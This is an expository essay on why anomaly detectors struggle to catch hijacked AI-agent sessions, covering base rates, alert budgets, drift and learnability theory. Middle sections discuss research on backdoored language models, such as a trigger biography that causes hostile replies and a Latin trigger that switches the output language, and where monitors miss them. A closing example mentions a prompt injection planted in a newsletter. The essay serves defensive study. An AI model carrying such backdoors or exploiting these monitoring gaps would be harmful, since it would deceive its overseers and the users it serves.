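Suppose now that the detector measures the right things and knows the exact density of benign data. One might expect the least dense observations to be the anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this does not follow, because density depends on how the data are represented. If f is an increasing function that converts a measurement x to a new scale, the density on the new scale is:

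p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / f′(x)

Here f′(x) is how much f stretches the scale around x. Stretching spreads observations out, which lowers their density, and squeezing raises it.

Suppose the sizes of benign files that agents send, in megabytes, have density p(x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1. A 1 MB file has a density of 1 and an anomaly score, −log p(x), of 0. A 100 MB file has a density of 0.0001 and a score of 9.2.

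If we now replace each size with the share of benign files that are no larger, given by the cumulative distribution function F(x) = 1 − 1/x, the 1 MB file becomes 0 and the 100 MB file becomes 0.99. The new density is the original density, 1/x², divided by the stretching rate F′(x), which is also 1/x². The new density is therefore 1 everywhere, and every file scores 0. The conversion loses no information, because we can recover the original sizes.

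The same method works for data with many variables, if one rescales each variable in turn according to its distribution given the earlier ones. Other conversions can reverse the ranking, giving the lowest density to the observations that had the highest. Le Lan and Dinh also consider typicality tests, which flag observations whose log-density is far from the average. These tests also fail on the uniform scale, because every observation there has the average log-density.

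No engineer would choose such a scale, but this choice relies on knowledge of attacks rather than the benign data. Engineers measure file size in megabytes because they suspect that theft involves large files. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that designers should state such prior knowledge explicitly.

Their result concerns continuous measurements. DeepLog and similar detectors assign probabilities to discrete events, and renaming an event does not change its probability. A designer still has to decide which events count as the same. When DeepLog removes the varying parts of a log message, it merges thousands of possible messages into one common event.

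### Unusual mechanisms inside a model

An attack on a neural network might produce ordinary-looking output through an unusual internal process. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag such cases by comparing a model's internal workings on a new input with its workings on trusted inputs. It assumes that attacks use mechanisms that are rare in normal operation, but it doesn't require a complete understanding of the model.

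Johnston and colleagues tested this on their "quirky" models, which answer correctly when a prompt contains one set of names and follow a faulty rule when it contains another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all five arithmetic tasks. On a task about the populations of cities, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.494 for Llama, about the same as guessing, and 0.909 for Mistral 7B. Llama had learned the faulty rule on this task, so there was anomalous behaviour to detect.

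In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by checking for that name. With 16 names each for normal and anomalous prompts, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. Some of the earlier success probably came from recognising a name rather than faulty reasoning.

Adding more detectors that read activations is unlikely to make up for a weak one, because their scores rose and fell together across tasks and layers. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor was 0.97, so where one failed the other usually failed too.

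Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, obtained much better results without comparing activations. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters. After each change, it measures the model's loss (a number that grows as the model gives less probability to an answer) on the new input and on a set of trusted inputs. It treats the model's original answer to the new input as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, such as a wing detector for recognising aeroplanes, their losses tend to rise and fall together. A low correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs indicates an anomaly.

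One reason to expect this to work on backdoors is that a backdoor must leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact, or testers will notice it. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of parameters that hardly affect ordinary answers, and its outputs should respond differently from ordinary ones when those parameters change. This gives premise 2 some support that doesn't depend on having seen the particular backdoor.

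Keenan and colleagues tested seven backdoor attacks on image classifiers across four datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They scored each defence with the defence effectiveness rating, which rises when the attack succeeds less often and falls when accuracy on clean images drops. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their new method averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% of the images poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For detectors that return a score, including their own, they used the threshold that gave the highest rating, so a company that had to set its threshold without examples of the attack would probably do worse.

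The advantage was larger on language models. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other detectors. The method needs far more computation than checking activations, as well as trusted inputs that the model is known to process normally. It also separated harmless pictures of an unfamiliar kind from familiar ones, so it can detect novelty in general, which helps with premise 2 but not premise 3.

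Backdoors learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, may be harder to find. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of three sizes whose developers had deliberately included a harmless backdoor, in which a sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues investigated whether the trigger uses a separate mechanism or the one the model normally uses to choose its language.

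They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. They copied each head's activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake Latin one, and measured how much more probable the foreign continuation became. They then did the same with ordinary French or German text in place of the trigger. Of the ten most important heads in each case, between three and six were the same. (They report this as a Jaccard index, the shared heads divided by all the distinct heads, of 0.18 to 0.43. Chance would give less than 0.01.)

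Lasnier and colleagues plausibly infer that detectors looking for unusual activations can miss backdoors that reuse ordinary circuits, but they did not run such a detector. The overlap was partial, and familiar heads can still be active in an unfamiliar combination, for example when the head for French becomes active in the middle of an English text. A detector could notice that combination unless users often ask for translations. Keenan and colleagues succeeded with language models that had acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, which does not show that their method would catch the backdoor Lasnier and colleagues studied. It is also unclear whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits in the same way.

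### Rare but harmless sessions

When a user sends a year of tax records to an accountant, the session is unusual, so a high anomaly score is statistically correct. The false positive comes from treating an unusual session as a sign of attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap.

Probability theory says exactly what is missing. For any given FPR, the detector with the highest recall is the one that flags the observations with the largest likelihood ratio:

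likelihood ratio = p_attack(x) / p_benign(x)

A detector trained only on benign data can estimate the benign density in the denominator of this fraction, but not the attack density in the numerator. Ranking observations by low benign density gives the same order as the likelihood ratio if the attack density is the same everywhere, but this cannot be checked from benign data. Le Lan and Dinh's result also means that an attack density that is constant on one scale will not be constant on another.

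Suppose one benign session in 10,000 sends out a year of tax records, and one hijacked session in 1,000 does the same, giving a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that one benign session in 1,000 sends a single contract to a new address, while half of all hijacked sessions do, giving a ratio of 500. The contract is much stronger evidence of an attack, but a detector that scores rarity flags the tax records first because they are rarer. To catch the contracts, it must also flag every other kind of benign session that is at least as rare.

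*AgentDrift* contains 1,500 harmless sessions with legitimate content that resembles an attack. The language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to check the labels misclassified some of them. DriftNet, which was trained on labelled examples, seldom flagged such sessions. Known examples of harmless but unusual sessions are therefore valuable, but they help less with new kinds of unusual behaviour. Detectors trained on labelled attacks can still fail on harmless content. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that some flag most harmless tool outputs while others flag none.

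### What theory can guarantee

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study when a learning algorithm can succeed with no examples of novel data. They call the task learnable if there is a single algorithm whose error, for every pair of benign and novel distributions under consideration, approaches the lowest possible for its class of detectors as the benign training data grow.

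A necessary condition for this, when the share α of novel data is unknown, is the linear condition:

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest benign error + α × lowest novel error

The detector can differ between the two terms on the right, so the condition holds only if a single detector does as well on the mixture as separate detectors would do on each part.

The condition fails when some benign sessions look the same as attacks. Suppose a detector sees only whether a session writes to a new address, and 10% of benign sessions and all attacks do. A detector that flags nothing makes no errors on benign sessions, and one that flags everything makes no errors on attacks, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. But no single detector achieves zero total error. If half of the sessions are attacks, flagging new addresses is the best choice and gives a total error of 5%. If fewer than about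 9% are attacks, flagging nothing produces fewer errors. An algorithm trained only on benign data cannot tell which case applies, so it cannot always make the right choice.

Fang and colleagues prove that detecting novel data from benign examples alone is not learnable if every pair of distributions is allowed, except for trivial classes of detectors. It can remain unlearnable even when benign and novel data never overlap, because a finite sample leaves gaps, and there is no way to tell from benign data whether a gap contains attacks or benign cases that have not yet appeared. For fully connected neural networks, the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

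They also give favourable cases, such as images whose subjects and styles clearly differ from the familiar ones, but conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the analysis to the AUROC and again find that some settings are unlearnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Several cases previously found unlearnable then become learnable, although some without overlap do not.

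These theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions. A company faces only one stream of benign activity and a limited number of attackers, so its detector may still work well. But it will do so only if attacks differ from benign activity in a way it can detect, and the company needs some reason to believe that they will.

### A test on unfamiliar attack policies

*SwarmReconGuard* shows how much can depend on such an assumption. It simulates an attack in which many accounts explore an online service together. Each account sends only three harmless-looking requests, but the group learns how the service works. Tavakkoli and colleagues simulated four kinds of benign traffic and seven attack policies, with 10 to 10,000 accounts at a time. The benign traffic included broad exploration and bulk downloads, so a detector could not succeed just by flagging wide or heavy use.

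The detectors were trained on benign traffic and two of the seven attack policies. The other five appeared only in the test, including one that spaced out its requests and one that hid the attackers among four times as many benign accounts. Tavakkoli and colleagues set the thresholds using 299 separate benign runs, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Known policies detected (80 runs) | Unseen policies detected (200 runs) | FPR (160 benign runs) |
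|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Hand-weighted features | 93.75% | 7.5% | 0.625% |
| Likelihood ratio accumulated over time | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |

The likelihood-ratio detector estimated p_attack from the two known policies, so the estimate was right for those policies but wrong for the unseen ones. Its AUROC on the unseen policies was still 0.748, which means the scores contained some information about unfamiliar attacks. However, most of those attacks scored below a threshold strict enough to avoid false positives.

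These detectors used knowledge of attacks, so the test does not directly measure what pure anomaly detection can do. Scores based only on benign traffic gave discouraging results, though. One detector, which compared recent traffic with a benign reference, flagged no attacks at its calibrated threshold. Another score measured how unusual the pattern of connections between accounts and resources was. When Tavakkoli and colleagues removed this score from a combined detector, detection rose from 8.2% to 28.9%, but the change also produced one false positive in 160 benign runs.

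In an offline test, they also held attack policies out of training and then tried to detect them. The combined detector found 39.3% of the held-out attacks at an FPR of 4.46%, while a likelihood-ratio detector found 19.6% at 1.79%. They had far fewer benign runs for setting these thresholds, so the figures are not directly comparable with the main results. At an FPR of 4.46%, the office-assistant company would get thousands of false positives a day.

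These experiments used an artificial service and scripted clients, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real attackers. Still, Sommer and Paxson would have predicted the gap between known and unseen policies. Learning worked very well for attacks that resembled the examples and poorly for attacks with the same goal but a different method.

### Narrowing the setting

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to narrow the scope of anomaly detection rather than abandon it. They recommended deciding exactly which attacks a detector should find and explaining why its features would reveal those attacks. The best reply to their objection builds on this advice. Premises 1 to 3 need to hold only for one kind of harm in one setting, and a defender can choose the setting.

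An address sweep like the one Sekar and colleagues detected can cause a burst of timeouts even when it comes from a new program, because an attacker who does not know which addresses are in use cannot avoid trying empty ones. The rate of timeouts is also normally steady enough for a sudden rise to suggest an attack.

The office-assistant company could apply the same reasoning to its payroll team. Suppose the team's agents write to only about forty addresses, and a new one appears a few times a year. If the agents can send data out only by email, a hijacker will usually need a new address to get the payroll data somewhere he can read it. The detector measures recipients, and harmless new ones are rare. The semantic gap is also much smaller, because the reviewer knows what the alarm means and can ask the payroll manager whether the new recipient is genuine.

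This narrower detector can find new ways of stealing payroll data, but it would miss a hijacked agent that changes the amount of a payment to an existing employee. An attacker who knows what the detector measures may also be able to make an attack look ordinary.

In a setting this narrow, a written rule forbidding payroll agents to write to addresses outside an approved list might work just as well. A learned profile is more useful where the normal pattern is stable but too complicated to write down, such as the usual rate of timeouts on a network or the order of messages in a program's log. General office work is also complicated, but it is much less stable, so rarity alone is weak evidence of an attack for a detector that covers all 100,000 daily sessions.

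## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Premise 5 requires alarms to arrive no faster than reviewers can check them. This is hard when attacks are rare, even if normal behaviour never changes. Suppose for now that benign activity at the office-assistant company stays exactly as it was during training.

The base rate, π, is the share of all observations that are attacks. Here it is 10 in 100,000 sessions, or 0.01%. Precision is the share of alarms that are attacks, which is the same as the probability that a session is an attack given that it raised an alarm. Bayes' rule gives this probability:

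P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

On the right, P(alarm | attack) is the recall, R, and P(attack) is π. An alarm can come from an attack, with probability πR, or from a benign session, with probability (1 − π)F, where F is the FPR. P(alarm) is the sum of the two, so:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the company's detector has a recall of 0.8 and an FPR of 1%. Each day it catches 8 of the 10 hijacked sessions and flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 benign ones. Precision is 8/1,008, or about 0.8%, so reviewers open about 126 alarms for every hijacking they find.

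Better recall hardly helps. If the detector caught all ten hijackings, precision would still be only 1%. Lowering the FPR helps much more, as these figures for a recall of 0.8 show:

| FPR | False positives a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 44% |
| 0.008% | 8 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 89% |

Precision is one half when false alarms are as common as true ones, which requires F = πR / (1 − π), or about 0.008%. The table is optimistic, because raising the threshold to lower the FPR usually reduces recall too.

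Current detectors have false-positive rates far above 0.008%. Skynet's rate of 0.89% would mean about 890 false positives a day at this company. Detectors do worse on unfamiliar attacks. At the company's base rate, the detector that did best on unseen policies in the *SwarmReconGuard* table would raise two true alarms and 1,250 false ones a day.

Confirming such a low FPR would also take a large test. If a detector raises no false positives on n independent benign sessions, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The company would therefore need about 37,500 benign sessions without a false positive, far more than the 562 in Skynet's test.

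The problem is hard to see in test data with many attacks. In Zavrak's main dataset, attacked sessions outnumber benign ones by about six to one. On that data, a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 99.8% and an F1 score of 0.89, compared with an F1 score of 0.016 at the company.

Accuracy, the share of all observations that a detector classifies correctly, is no better a guide. A detector that never raises an alarm classifies 99.99% of the company's sessions correctly, while the one that catches eight hijackings a day classifies only 99.0% correctly. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects that accuracy gives equal weight to catching an attack and to passing a harmless observation, which is worth nothing to a defender.

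### Axelsson's argument

People often ignore how common a condition is when they judge what a positive result means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses this example to introduce the same problem in computer security.

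Axelsson imagines a small computer network with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. The network produces a million audit records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records belong to intrusions, a base rate of 0.00002. Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

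With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer sees about one false alarm a day. Precision is then about 67% if the detector catches every intrusion and 58% if it catches 70% of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer sees 100 false alarms a day, and precision is only about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion.

Axelsson thought that an officer might have time to investigate 100 alarms a day, but would learn to ignore them if only two were real. He concluded that a useful detector needed a false-positive rate below about 1 in 100,000. The probability part of his argument follows from Bayes' rule, but his claim about how officers would react had much weaker support, because nobody had yet run experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most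 people would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false.

He then compared his requirement with published results. The anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while a few detectors of other types came close to meeting it. He added that proving detectors could never meet the requirement would take just as much work as proving that they could. Those detectors are now outdated, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

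A detector can be useful even if its precision is well below one half, as long as it raises few alarms. Suppose the company's payroll agents write to four harmless new recipients a year, and a hijacker writes to a new address once every two years. If the detector flags every new recipient, its precision is 11%, but the payroll manager has to answer a question only four or five times a year.

### Changing the assumptions

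A company can change one of these assumptions, the unit it counts. Erbacher applied Axelsson's reasoning to individual network packets. In his example, an organisation receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and its detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, producing about 443,000 false positives an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, the organisation needs almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation is a good reason not to ask people to review packets one by one, but it does not rule out detectors that score larger units.

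Larger units may barely reduce the number of false alarms, though. Suppose the office-assistant company has 20,000 users who each start five sessions a day, and it raises at most one alarm per user per day. If each session independently has a 1% chance of a false positive, about 4.9% of users will have at least one on a given day. That is about 980 false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 if every flagged session raised its own alarm. Grouping works much better when false positives share a cause, such as one user's new invoice template setting off fifty alarms, or when an attack produces several pieces of evidence that benign activity seldom produces together.

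In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this second possibility by ranking alarms on simple properties, including how many different kinds of alarm the same machine had raised at about the same time. On one simulated company network, 44 of 9,186 alarms were true. The top tenth of their ranking contained 43 of the 44, while ranking by the severity of the rule that raised the alarm would have put about 29 there. About 4.7% of the alarms in the top tenth were true, ten times the share in the whole set, but most were still false. The ranking also relied on alarms raised up to half an hour after the one being ranked. Without these later alarms, its average AUROC over eight datasets fell from 0.92 to 0.75.

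Grouping alarms can also discard information that investigators need. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied alarms at an American supercomputing centre, where the monitoring software merged many scans by one attacker into a single alarm. This reduced the number of alarms but left out which machines the attacker had scanned. The researchers could identify the targets for only about half of the 14.4 million alarms until they searched a much larger log of network connections.

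Precision also depends on what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 of those 14.4 million alarms, about 0.01%, to the three attacks that succeeded in the 20-month period. One attack caused 1,101 of these alarms, and another caused only one, on a day with almost 25,000 alarms. At least 27% of the 14.4 million alarms came from failed attempts, and at least 49% were benign triggers, which correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. If failed attempts count as attacks, precision is at least 27% rather than 0.01%. The lower figure is more relevant for someone looking for a compromised machine. These alarms came from hand-written rules, so low precision is not unique to anomaly detectors.

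Axelsson's requirement of a precision of about one half does not account for the cost of a missed attack. Suppose each review costs the company $15 and each hijacking it catches saves $20,000. Reviewing an alarm is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.075% chance of being an attack (15/20,000). At an FPR of 1%, reviews cost about $1,890 per hijacking found, so checking all 1,008 alarms a day would save money. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a serious alarm. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would require about 32 full-time reviewers.

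This calculation may overstate the value of reviewing alarms. The company's alarms come too late to stop a theft, so catching a hijacking may save less than $20,000. The company also has to know how common attacks are, and *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that this may mean estimating the base rate of unknown attacks. Finally, the calculation assumes that someone who has dismissed 125 harmless alarms will recognise the next one as an attack.

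### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC depends only on how attacks rank against benign observations, so it is the same whether a company has ten attacks a day or ten thousand. It also averages performance over every FPR, but a company that is rarely attacked can use only very low ones.

Two hypothetical detectors for the office assistant show that a higher AUROC does not always mean a more useful detector. The first scores every attack above 99.9% of benign sessions and below the other 0.1%. Its AUROC is 0.999, but about 100 benign sessions a day score higher than every attack. The second scores 80% of attacks above every benign session and the other 20% at random. Its AUROC is only 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but it is clearly the better choice for the company because it can catch eight hijackings a day without any false positives.

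Real results at a fixed threshold can also look much worse than the AUROC suggests. *RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) presents a detector that compares the mix of event types in each period of a log with the benign mix. An event type with a benign share of q and a new share of p adds (p − q)²/q to the anomaly score. For example, if one source's share of failed logins rises from 2% to 30%, it adds 0.28²/0.02 = 3.92, even if the total number of failed logins stays the same. RankShift then uses conformal p-values to decide when to raise an alarm.

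One test of RankShift used ten million messages from the Thunderbird supercomputer, divided into one-minute periods. The AUROC was 0.983, but at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, RankShift detected only 21.3% of the anomalous periods and flagged 4.6% of the benign ones. At a nominal rate of 1%, it detected 2.4% of the anomalous periods.

Ahmed's explanation, that the AUROC covers all thresholds while recall describes just one, is correct but can account for only part of the gap between them. The benign mix for the AUROC came from the first half of the log, while the mix for the alarm rates came from part of the second half. If a single set of scores had produced all the recalls Ahmed reports, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.94. Even an AUROC of 0.94, which would look excellent in most papers, is compatible with missing almost four-fifths of anomalies at an FPR of about 5%.

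Uetz and colleagues recommend also looking at average precision when analysts can review only a small fraction of alarms. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and false positives near the top of the ranking lower it much more than those further down. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the base rate, so a score from a test set full of attacks does not carry over to a setting where attacks are rare.

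### What false positives cost reviewers

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The interviews suggested that most of these alarms were benign triggers, meaning that legitimate activity had set them off. One customer, for instance, sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for database attacks because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

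Studies disagree about whether false positives are a major problem for analysts, possibly because the term is used in different ways. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed analysts who did not think they were. Alahmadi and colleagues later found that many analysts call an alarm a false positive only if a faulty tool caused it, and not if the tool worked as designed but the activity was harmless. Both kinds of alarm take time to check.

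Alahmadi and colleagues warn that repeated checking can exhaust analysts and make them less responsive to alarms. They cite the theft of credit-card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A detector found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust of the alarm may have contributed, but the case does not show that earlier false positives caused the inaction.

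Reviewers also make mistakes when they do examine an alarm. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European centre six cases built from real alarms there. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. This was a small study at one centre, and the researchers chose the cases to vary in difficulty.

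Suppose the office-assistant company's reviewers also correctly judged 83% of true alarms and 83% of false ones. Of the 1,008 alarms a day, they would correctly confirm between six and seven hijackings and wrongly report about 170 benign sessions as attacks. Even after a person had reviewed every alarm, precision would be only about 4%.

### Alert budgets

An alert budget is the number of alarms that reviewers can properly check in a given period. Three people who each work eight hours a day and spend 15 minutes on each alarm have a budget of 96 alarms a day. That is close to a typical organisation's load. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of about 100 alarms a day and almost 1,000 in the largest environments, although other reports give figures above 10,000.

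If the company raises 1,008 alarms and its reviewers pick 100 at random, they will find fewer than one hijacking a day, and effective recall will fall from 80% to 8%. It makes more sense to start with the highest scores, as Uetz and colleagues recommend, and continue until time runs out. A budget of about 100 alarms corresponds to an FPR of about 0.1%, so the important question is how many attacks the detector catches at that FPR. (A slower automatic check could also discard some alarms before anyone sees them.)

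In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured detectors this way in a simulated company with 200 employees. The simulation produced about 415,000 events a day, including harmless activity that resembled attacks. The budget was ten false positives a day.

| Method | Attacks found at its usual threshold | False positives a day at that threshold | Attacks found within the budget |
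|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Profiles of each person, device and service | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Prediction of the next event | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined signals, spread across linked accounts and machines | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The second and third methods are anomaly detectors much like those in earlier sections. Each found more than half of the attacks at its usual threshold but almost none within the budget. The last two methods combine evidence from several detectors about the same person or machine. Each signal has a weight w between 0 and 1, which is lower if its rule fires often, and it raises the current risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Three signals with a weight of 0.4 each therefore produce a risk of 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78, which is enough for an alarm, although no single one would be. The last method also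 passes part of each weight to linked accounts and machines, and it takes its signals from rules with exceptions for known harmless activity.

Ranking alarms by how rare their type is does not always put the important ones first. When Uetz and colleagues tried this, the average AUROC was no better than chance. A likely reason is that attacks caused between 31% and 98% of the alarms in several of their datasets, so the rare types there were often benign.

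Canale's results are probably a best case, because the simulation logged every system and usually recorded how accounts and machines were connected. On real logs without those connections, the same methods found almost nothing within the budget. They also did much worse on attacks Canale had not seen when tuning the rules. On ten types added afterwards, the recall of the last method in the table fell from 97% to 30%.

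A threshold chosen in advance does not guarantee that alarms will stay within the budget either. Canale set thresholds on three simulated companies and tested them on seven others from the same simulator. Each of the better methods exceeded ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven. Reviewing a fixed number of cases avoids this problem but can mean finding fewer attacks. A case contains all the alarms about one person or machine in 24 hours. With the last method, a team that opened the ten highest-scoring cases each day would have found 46% of attacks. The budget also becomes harder to meet as an organisation grows. When Canale multiplied the number of people and the amount of traffic by ten, the recall of one combined method within the budget fell from 62% to 32%, because there was ten times as much benign activity for each attack.

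## What it means for normal behaviour to change

The calculations about rare attacks assumed that benign activity stays as it was during training. At a company whose agents work for thousands of people, benign activity will change as customers, tools and tasks change. A setting is non-stationary when the distribution of its data changes over time. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) allows every observation to have its own distribution and defines drift between two moments as a difference between their distributions. Only some kinds of drift violate premise 4, that the profile still describes benign activity.

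### What can change

Let x be the detector's measurements of a session and y the truth about it, benign or attack. There are two ways to split their joint probability:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each set of measurements occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that a session with those measurements is benign or an attack. P(y) gives the base rate, and P(x | y) describes what benign sessions and attacks look like. Each part can change:

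| What changes | Example at the office-assistant company | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs alone, P(x) | A new customer, an accountancy firm, often sends tax records to outside addresses | False-positive rate |
| What counts as benign, P(y given x) | The contract with the marketing firm ends, so sending it the contact file is no longer allowed | Recall and false-positive rate, although every score stays the same |
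| The base rate, P(y) | A criminal group targets the service, and hijackings rise from 10 a day to 100 | Precision |
| The attacks, P(x given attack) | Attackers stop stealing contact files and start changing the bank details on invoices | Recall |

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call a change in P(x) alone virtual drift and a change in P(y | x) real drift. Other researchers call these changes data drift and concept drift, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains, though many use "concept drift" for both.

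Pure cases are uncommon, because the two ways of splitting the probability describe the same sessions. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.8 and an FPR of 1%. If hijackings rise from 10 a day to 100, both rates stay the same, but the chance that an alarm is an attack rises from 0.8% to 7.4%. Similarly, if the accountancy firm's sessions look like some hijackings, a session of that kind is now less likely to be an attack.

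### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Suppose the company replaces the language model behind its agents on Monday night, and the new version checks the calendar before it drafts any reply. On Tuesday, most sessions contain a calendar call that Monday's sessions lacked. This is sudden drift. Releasing a new tool to every user on the same day has a similar effect.

In gradual drift, old and new behaviour coexist until the new replaces the old, for example while departments switch one by one to a new way of searching files. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish this from incremental drift, in which behaviour passes through intermediate stages without a clear boundary. This would happen if users trusted their agents with slightly longer tasks each month.

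In recurring drift, old behaviour returns. The agents, for example, send tax records to accountants every spring and stop by summer. A detector trained on data from June to December has no examples of these transfers in its profile, so it treats them as new the next spring, even though they happen every year.

Software updates cause many changes in normal behaviour. For *Protecting a Moving Target* (2009), Maggi, Robertson and colleagues visited 2,264 websites every hour for about eleven weeks and found that the number of forms changed on 41% of them. In one of their examples, a web forum's date field accepts only digits and slashes until an update allows "3 May 2009". A detector that learned the old format will flag the new one.

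The apparent size of a change depends on which periods one compares. April's sessions differ a lot from March's but perhaps hardly at all from those of the previous April. Gower-Winter and colleagues give the example of an average that rises steadily from 0 to 10. The first half of the record averages roughly 2.5 and the second roughly 7.5, so comparing the two halves shows only half of the change.

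Khan and Sadaoui add that new behaviour has to last for some time before anyone can tell it from noise. If agents suddenly export many files on a Monday, the company may have to wait days to learn whether this is a new habit, and waiting is harmful if the cause is an attack.

### Normality shift

Han and colleagues study what happens to detectors trained only on normal data. They divide the possible observations into a normal region, X_N, and an abnormal one, and define normality shift as a change in:

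P(x ∈ X_N, y) = P(x) × P(y | x ∈ X_N)

In plainer terms, this covers changes in how often people do various harmless things and changes in which things are harmless.

Changes in attacks do not affect the training of such a detector, because training uses no attacks. If attackers switch from stealing contact files to editing bank details, retraining on the same benign sessions would give the same profile, while a classifier trained on the thefts would be out of date. Recall can still fall if the new attacks look more ordinary than the old ones, so Han and colleagues' claim that anomaly detection is immune to changes in attacks is true only of training.

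Anomaly detectors are more sensitive to changes in benign activity than classifiers trained on known attacks. When a company adds a calendar tool, the classifier may raise no extra false alarms while the anomaly detector raises thousands.

Han and colleagues concentrate on changes in P(y | x) because, they argue, a change in P(x) alone does not reduce a model's performance. I expect that to be true of a model that classifies every kind of session correctly, but an anomaly detector flags some rare benign sessions. If a new customer makes those sessions common, false positives increase even though what counts as benign has not changed.

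A company cannot observe the true distribution of benign activity, so Han and colleagues use the distribution of the detector's scores instead. They compare the scores of older observations, already checked as normal, with those of recent ones. If 1% of the office assistant's sessions scored 60 or more during training and 6% do so this week, the profile fits recent activity less well, whatever the reason. This comparison needs only one number per session, the score that determines the alarms. But it can miss changes, for example if one new tool raises some scores while another lowers as many others.

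Recent sessions may include attacks, so a change in the scores may not be a normality shift. At the usual base rate, however, attacks would barely affect the comparison. If all ten of the day's hijacked sessions scored 100, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the share above 60. A rise from 1% to 6% means about 5,000 extra high-scoring sessions a day, so either something harmless has changed or the company faces an attack hundreds of times larger than usual.

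### When a harmless change and an attack look the same

Suppose each of those 5,000 sessions uploads a folder to the same outside storage service. The company may have given its agents a new backup tool, or attackers may have hidden an instruction in a newsletter that thousands of users receive. The detector records the number of files, their sizes and the destination, and these have the same distribution in both cases.

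Any rule that uses only these measurements has the same probability, a, of accepting the change as harmless in both cases, because the measurements have the same distribution. The rule is right with probability a if the cause is the backup tool, and with probability 1 − a if the cause is an attack. These probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. A larger model doesn't help, and neither does collecting more sessions if those sessions also have the same distribution in both cases.

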